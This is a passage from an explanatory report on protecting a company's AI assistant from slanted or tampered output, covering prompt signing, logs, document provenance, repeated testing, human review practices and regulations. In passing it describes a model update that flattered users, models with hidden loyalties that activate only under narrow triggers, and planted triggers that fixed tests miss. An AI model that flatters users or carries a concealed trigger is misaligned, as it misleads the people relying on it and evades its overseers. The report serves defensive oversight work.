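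Pinning a model version delays fixes as well as faults. If the manufacturer had pinned the flattering version, it would have kept using that version after OpenAI restored the old one. A fix for a security flaw would also wait unless the company made an exception for urgent updates. Vendors also retire old versions, so a company can't postpone the change forever.

Pinning also keeps only the model constant, not the servers that run it or the documents it reads. In 2025, Anthropic's servers started producing worse answers even though the parameters of Claude's models hadn't changed, and a pinned model will still repeat whatever is in an out-of-date supplier review. Pinning also doesn't remove any bias the model already had.

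### Protecting the prompt

The simplest protection for a system prompt is to store it apart from user data, where the assistant's software can read but not change it. McKinsey reportedly kept the prompts for its AI assistant, Lilli, in the same database as users' messages, so one flaw gave an intruder access to both.

A digital signature can reveal an unauthorized edit. It works as follows:

1. Two people review a new prompt and approve the exact text.
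2. A program uses a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from that text.
3. Before the assistant uses the prompt, its software checks the text against the signature with a matching public key.
4. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails. The software then loads the last approved version and sends an alert.

An intruder who could write to the database would still need the secret key to forge a signature, so the company must keep the key outside the database. A signature that required two people's keys would have made it harder for one insider to change Grok's prompt without review. The same method can protect other shared instructions, such as the skills employees upload.

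A signature doesn't guarantee that an approved instruction is wise. Anthropic tested its 100-word limit for weeks before releasing it, and two reviewers might see nothing wrong with "do not dwell on minor delivery problems". An intruder who replaced the checking software could bypass the signature, and the employer doesn't control the part of the prompt that the vendor writes. Reviews also slow down repairs. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, which would have been harder if the change had needed a second reviewer who was unavailable.

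An alert on every edit is cheaper than a signature and would work even where the vendor's product doesn't support signing. The alert should go to someone other than the person who made the edit, since an administrator bribed by the foundry would ignore it.

Logs help a company trace the affected answers after it discovers a fault. For each answer, the log should record the time, the user, the versions of the model and prompt, and the documents the assistant retrieved. If the manufacturer discovers on Friday that somebody altered the prompt on Tuesday, it can list the answers from those days and recheck the contracts that relied on them. Without a log, it must recheck everything or guess which contracts were affected. But a log of employees' questions is sensitive, as the messages exposed in Lilli show. The company could limit how long it keeps the log and who can read it, and nobody who can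 edit the prompt should be able to edit the log.

### Knowing where documents came from

Controls on prompts don't cover the documents the assistant reads, such as a flattering brochure from the foundry. The corresponding controls for documents are restricted write access, source labels, and separate storage for AI-drafted text.

Restricted access lets only certain people or programs add to the store the assistant treats as reliable. Supplier emails could go into a separate store, so that the assistant can still find them but presents their contents as the supplier's account. This would stop an outsider from passing off a forged delivery record as the manufacturer's. It wouldn't stop a dishonest employee with access, and a store that is too hard to add to will go out of date. The company should also record deletions, moves and label changes, because hiding the court filing would do as much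 damage as adding a forgery.

A label should list a document's author, date, and sources. If every favorable document about the foundry is labeled "supplied by the foundry", an analyst can see that five citations come from one source. Labels probably work better as instructions to the retrieval software than as warnings to people, since the warnings in the writing experiments didn't help.

Separating AI-drafted text from original records is meant to keep one faulty draft from becoming a source for the next. When an analyst asks for facts, the assistant could search only the original records, and it could search earlier drafts only on request. Suppose each faulty document leads to 0.9 others on average, so that one faulty review eventually results in ten faulty documents, including itself. If the separation prevents 80% of that copying, each document leads to 0.18 others, and the expected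 total falls to about 1.2.

The 80% figure is only an illustration, and mixed authorship would make it hard to achieve. If an analyst corrects two sentences of an AI draft and saves it under their own name, most software would label the document as human. An AI label would have to follow the text from the moment the assistant produced it, and an analyst could still retype the conclusion into a new file. Separation would also make it harder for the assistant to access good reviews that started as AI drafts.

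### Asking the same questions every day

The employer can test the assistant by writing a fixed set of questions, asking them every day, and comparing the new answers with earlier ones. The comparison can reveal a change in the model, the prompt or the documents, even if nobody knows which of them has changed.

The number of answers needed depends on how much they normally vary. Tests conventionally aim for 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. If s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the shift to detect, the number needed in each of two groups is about:

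n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

The employer could also look for the slant in its staff's judgments. If individual estimates of the foundry's risk have a standard deviation of 20 points and the slant shifts them by 5, then s/d is 4 and the test needs about 250 people in each group. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing that exposes an organization to a system gradually. The manufacturer could give an update to twenty analysts first, but comparing them with the other twenty wouldn't reveal a shift of this size.

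Testing the assistant directly is far easier. If its estimates vary by 10 points from one run to the next and an update shifts them by 10, s/d is 1 and about 16 answers from each version are enough to detect the shift. The assistant can answer the same question 16 separate times in minutes, whereas an analyst would remember the first reply.

Omissions need a different score, such as whether the answer mentions the lawsuit. If the share of answers that mention it falls from 90% to 50%, about 17 answers per version will usually reveal the change. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 answers per version. A simple program can search for the word "lawsuit", which is cruder but safer than asking another model to mark the answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they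 would have made the same mistake.

Testing more questions produces more false alarms. At 5% significance, a daily set of 100 questions would produce about five a day, and people would soon ignore them. Cutting this to about one every 20 days requires a significance level of 0.05% for each question, which raises the number of answers needed per version from 16 to about 38. Running the models may not cost much. Josef Chen's reported experiments, which included 67 models, cost about $270 in total, though a long research report costs more than an answer to a mathematics problem. Writing good questions and investigating alarms would probably cost more than running the models.

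It would help to run the questions on both a frozen set of documents about an invented supplier and the live document store. With the frozen set, any lasting change in the answers must come from the model, the prompt or the software. With the live store, the test can also detect a forged or missing file, but any real news about the foundry will raise an alarm too.

To detect a bias the assistant has had from the start, the company needs test cases with a known fair answer. Real suppliers that later went bankrupt can be unreliable test cases because the model may have read about the bankruptcy in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 27% of the forecasting questions showed signs of this problem. An invented supplier avoids it, and can serve as a test case if several careful analysts have first agreed, without the assistant, on what its file shows.

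### Topics and triggers that the questions miss

A fixed test covers only what its writers thought of. If a manufacturer with 1,000 suppliers tests the assistant's answers about 100 of them, a slant on one supplier chosen at random has a 90% chance of falling outside the test. Someone who knows which suppliers are tested can slant the answers about one that isn't.

The manufacturer could keep the test list secret and change it daily. If it picked 100 suppliers at random each day, the chance of testing a given foundry at least once in 30 days would be about 96%. It would need a baseline for every supplier. It has a list of its suppliers, but not of the other questions analysts might ask, such as whether a new alloy is safe or a trade rule is about to change.

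Some faults appear only in certain contexts. A model might soften its answers only when the user works in purchasing, the contract is above a certain value, or the question contains a particular phrase. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved normally outside the narrow conditions that triggered their loyalty. A test account has no mailbox, no assistant memory and different file permissions, so testers using it may never see the answer that an analyst gets.

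Before switching, the company could run a sample of the analysts' real questions, with their usual settings and files, through the old and new versions and compare the answers. This would cover more of these contexts, but it would expose employees' work to whoever runs the test. It would also cover only situations that have already come up, so it would miss a planted trigger such as a product code that the foundry will introduce next spring.

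## Which working practices and rules limit the damage?

Automated tests can miss a slant that affects only one foundry, so users also have to be able to catch it. Warning them isn't enough. Warnings didn't protect people in the writing experiments, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's mistakes but often followed them anyway.

A general warning doesn't identify which sentence is slanted or in which direction, while a specific procedure at least gives people something to do. An analyst who responds to the warning by trusting the whole foundry report a little less will discount the true facts too, and still won't know about the lawsuit. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, raise a similar objection to the training of intelligence analysts. They argue that warning everyone against overconfidence may just make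 people underconfident, and they cite studies in which analysts' forecasts were already underconfident.

### Recording a judgment first

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it, and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the software reveals the AI's answer. An analyst might write: "Renew for one year. Two late deliveries that I know of. 60%." Any later change to the decision is then visible. The proposal leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on AI or just makes people stick to their own mistakes.

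*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), an early test, found that people corrected more of an AI's errors when they were slowed down before seeing its suggestions. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. When the AI was wrong, people in these slower designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so slowing people down undid less than half of the damage. The slower designs made no difference to accuracy over all the questions.

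Recording a judgment can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI disagreed, but switched only 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

The protection also depends on how confident people are in the judgment they record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 82% of the cases where they had been least confident, but in only 36% of those where they had been most confident. The study had only 27 participants, but it suggests that recording a judgment protects an analyst less when they are looking up an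 unfamiliar supplier.

Forming a judgment before consulting the AI takes little extra time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors either judge a case before consulting an AI or consult it from the start. Judging first added about a minute to a case that otherwise took ten and a half. Excluding doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to a minute and a half. Doctors who judged first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects against a slanted AI.

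In the same trial, doctors who made their diagnoses first pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering them, yet in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, the overlap was complete in only 3% of cases. An analyst who wants a second opinion on the foundry should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

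### Giving reasons

An employer can also require people to justify accepting the AI's suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, even though they saw an on-screen note that AI can make mistakes. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41% of the flawed ones, and they accepted just as many of the good suggestions as the first group did.

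Writing reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from two minutes to five among students who didn't simply accept everything. Many of the reasons were shallow. One student defended a suggestion that came with invented references by writing "extra evidence always nice".

Prompts to think critically don't always help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Before reviewing a draft, some people had to identify the assumptions in the AI's plan for it, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no prompt. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those with no prompt. Doing both didn't help either. When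 the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those with no prompt, which contradicts the raw results. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they like is a poor way for an employer to choose one.

### Opening the original sources

Analysts can read the delivery records and other documents behind the most important facts, preferably before reading the assistant's summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reading order on 278 people, who judged four Amazon products from an AI summary and customers' reviews. The summary influenced people more when they read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. People often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Judging consumer products is not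 much like assessing a foundry, but reading the sources before the summary takes no more work than reading them afterward.

Opening the assistant's citations can expose an invented or misquoted source, but it won't reveal a lawsuit involving a supplier if the assistant never cited it. At least one search has to start outside the assistant, such as with a court register, a credit report or a phone call to another of the supplier's customers. This might take twenty minutes per supplier, which is too long for every question but reasonable for a contract.

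### Structured techniques and assigned dissent

Since 2004, US law has required intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods for avoiding bias. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Its inventor, Richards Heuer, doubted that the method needed testing and preferred to rely on "common sense judgment".

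*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. They had to estimate the chances that a detained man belonged to each of four invented tribes, using the size of each tribe and twelve clues. Analysts who had learned the technique were better at judging which clues were useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than the other analysts', possibly because the technique ignores evidence in an explanation's favor. Dhami and colleagues (2019) add that it can give the wrong probabilities when some explanations are much more likely than others from the start.

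Mandel and colleagues got better results with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the typical error by 61%. But averaging wouldn't remove a slant that all forty purchasing analysts had picked up from the same assistant. The table of hypotheses wouldn't help much either, because an analyst who hasn't heard of the lawsuit can't include it.

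Another of these techniques is assigned dissent, in which one person has to argue against the proposed decision. Agencies adopted most of these techniques with little testing. A dissenter could spend an hour or two building the case against the foundry. Asking the assistant for the worst facts might bring up the lawsuit, but the dissenter also needs outside sources in case the court filing is missing from the document store. Rotating the role would keep colleagues from ignoring one person as a habitual pessimist.

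### A second team without the assistant

Berger and colleagues propose another option, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides when the two disagree. Using people's existing answers, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The second person would be needed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

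However, when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than showing people its advice. The arithmetic explains why this is a poor defense against a slanted assistant. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the AI is wrong, the procedure gives the right answer only when both people are right:

chance of a right answer = *p* × *p*

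If *p* is 0.8, this is 64%, whereas one person who never consulted the AI would be right 80% of the time. The procedure does well on average because the AI is usually right, but an employer worried about tampering can't assume that.

For its most important decisions, the manufacturer could instead give the question to two people who don't use the assistant and haven't seen the memo. They would work from original records and outside sources, and write down their conclusion and the facts behind it. If their conclusion differed from the memo's, the two teams would compare evidence instead of voting. At three days each, this would take six person-days per decision.

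### Staying able to work without it

A second team is useful only if its members can still do the work unaided. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people who rely on GPS learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. Early studies of students suggest that AI can harm learning, though other studies find benefits when people use it intermittently or attempt the problem themselves first.

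To maintain their skills, analysts could do some supplier reviews without the assistant. If a review takes two hours with the assistant and six without it, doing one in ten unaided adds 20% to total reviewing time, and doing one in fifty adds 4%. The unaided reviews also prepare staff for an outage and give the company something to compare the assisted reviews with. None of the studies described here tested how much practice purchasing analysts would need.

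### One memo, three readers

Many companies rely on human review to catch AI errors, but experienced reviewers can miss them even with the original evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

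A reviewer who uses the same assistant as the author is in a worse position. Suppose an analyst writes a memo recommending a two-year extension of the foundry's contract, with $2 million in advance payments:

1. The author asks the assistant for the foundry's record. The draft describes the late shipments as "minor delays" and leaves out the lawsuit. The author opens all four citations, finds that they support the text, and signs the memo.
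2. The reviewer pastes the memo into the assistant and asks whether anything is wrong or missing. The assistant searches the same documents under the same instructions and finds no contradiction. It may also be influenced by the memo's conclusion, as the AI in the doctors' trial was by their diagnoses. The reviewer improves a heading and approves the memo.
3. An executive asks the assistant to reduce the board's papers to one page. "Minor delays" becomes "generally reliable delivery". The directors read this page first, and most don't open the memo.

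The board has a recommendation that three people appear to have checked, but all of them relied on one account of the foundry. The lawsuit isn't in anything they read, so if each reader had only a 5% chance of noticing the omission, all three would miss it about 86% of the time. A fourth reader with the same assistant would reduce that only to 81%.

Changing how the reviewer works would help more. The reviewer could start with only the foundry's name and the proposed decision, spend two hours on the delivery records and a court search, and write down the most important facts before opening the memo. The author could also write the board's summary without the assistant and include the strongest argument against the contract.

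### Contracts and rules

An employer can ask its AI vendor for advance notice of changes to the model, the vendor's part of the system prompt and the search software. The contract could also require the vendor to report any fault that may have affected past answers, so the employer knows which decisions to recheck. But a vendor can't report a fault it hasn't found, and Anthropic took weeks to recognize its serving faults in 2025. A company with forty users may also have little power to change a vendor's standard terms.

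Rules from outside the organization mostly cover particular industries or uses. The US intelligence community's standards are the most relevant to the analysts' problem. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in the 2015 text that Mandel and Tetlock quote, requires analysts to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgment. A companion directive, 206, covers how to cite sources. A purchasing department that adopted similar standards would cite the delivery records themselves, not the assistant's summary.

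In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on the risk of bad decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. They also expected banks to check models bought from vendors. But they wrote the guidance for quantitative models, such as those that estimate credit losses, so it is an awkward fit for an assistant that drafts text.

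The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage their dependence on technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. Such suppliers must also give notice of developments that could seriously affect their service. DORA is mainly about outages and security. An intruder's change to a system prompt could count as an incident, but an update that made the model flatter users probably wouldn't, because nobody would have breached security.

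The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that overseers can override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and consumer credit scoring, but not ordinary research on suppliers.

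In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued instructions in December on contract terms and on what vendors must supply, such as descriptions of their models and a way for users to report bad answers. These rules focus on political slant and cover only federal purchases.

| Rule | Outages | Slanted output |
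|---|---|---|
| Contract requiring notice of changes | Only if it also covers service levels | Only from changes or faults the vendor knows about |
| US intelligence standards | No | Yes, through sourcing and reasoning |
| 2011 US bank guidance | Not its main aim | Yes, for quantitative models |
| DORA | Yes | Mainly after a security breach |
| AI Act's automation bias provision | No | Yes, for high-risk uses |
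| US federal purchasing rules | No | Yes, mainly political slant |

None of these rules would require the manufacturer to check what its assistant says about a foundry.

### Matching safeguards to the decision

The manufacturer could save the time-consuming safeguards for decisions that are hard to reverse and would do a lot of harm if wrong. The times below are rough estimates.

| Decision | Safeguard | Extra time |
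|---|---|---|
| One small order | Usual checks only | None |
| One-year renewal, with a backup supplier | Record a judgment first and open the main records | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Two-year contract with advance payments | Also search an outside source, and have the reviewer start from the records | Half a day |
| Dropping the only backup supplier | Also use a second team without the assistant | About six working days |

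The company should also watch for small decisions that add up. Forty modest renewals with the same foundry in one month amount to one large decision, even if no single contract would qualify for careful review.

Even this scheme may cost more than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant is slanted on the question, *q* the chance that the slant changes the decision, *c* the chance that the safeguard catches it, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. The safeguard then pays for itself only if:

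cost < *p* × *q* × *c* × *L*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *q* is 20% and *c* is 50%. The safeguard is then worth a thousandth of the possible loss. A second team that costs $5,000 pays for itself only if a wrong decision would cost more than $5 million, while for a $20 check the threshold is $20,000. If *p* is really 0.1%, both thresholds are ten times higher, and the manufacturer would hardly ever need a second team.

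Nobody has measured *p* for a purchasing department. The formula also leaves out the benefit of catching ordinary mistakes, which may be greater than the benefit of protecting against slant. It also leaves out the harm done when people commit to their own judgment and then reject good advice. A company with reliable suppliers and modest contracts could reasonably decide to open the main records, make one outside search before signing anything large, and do no more.
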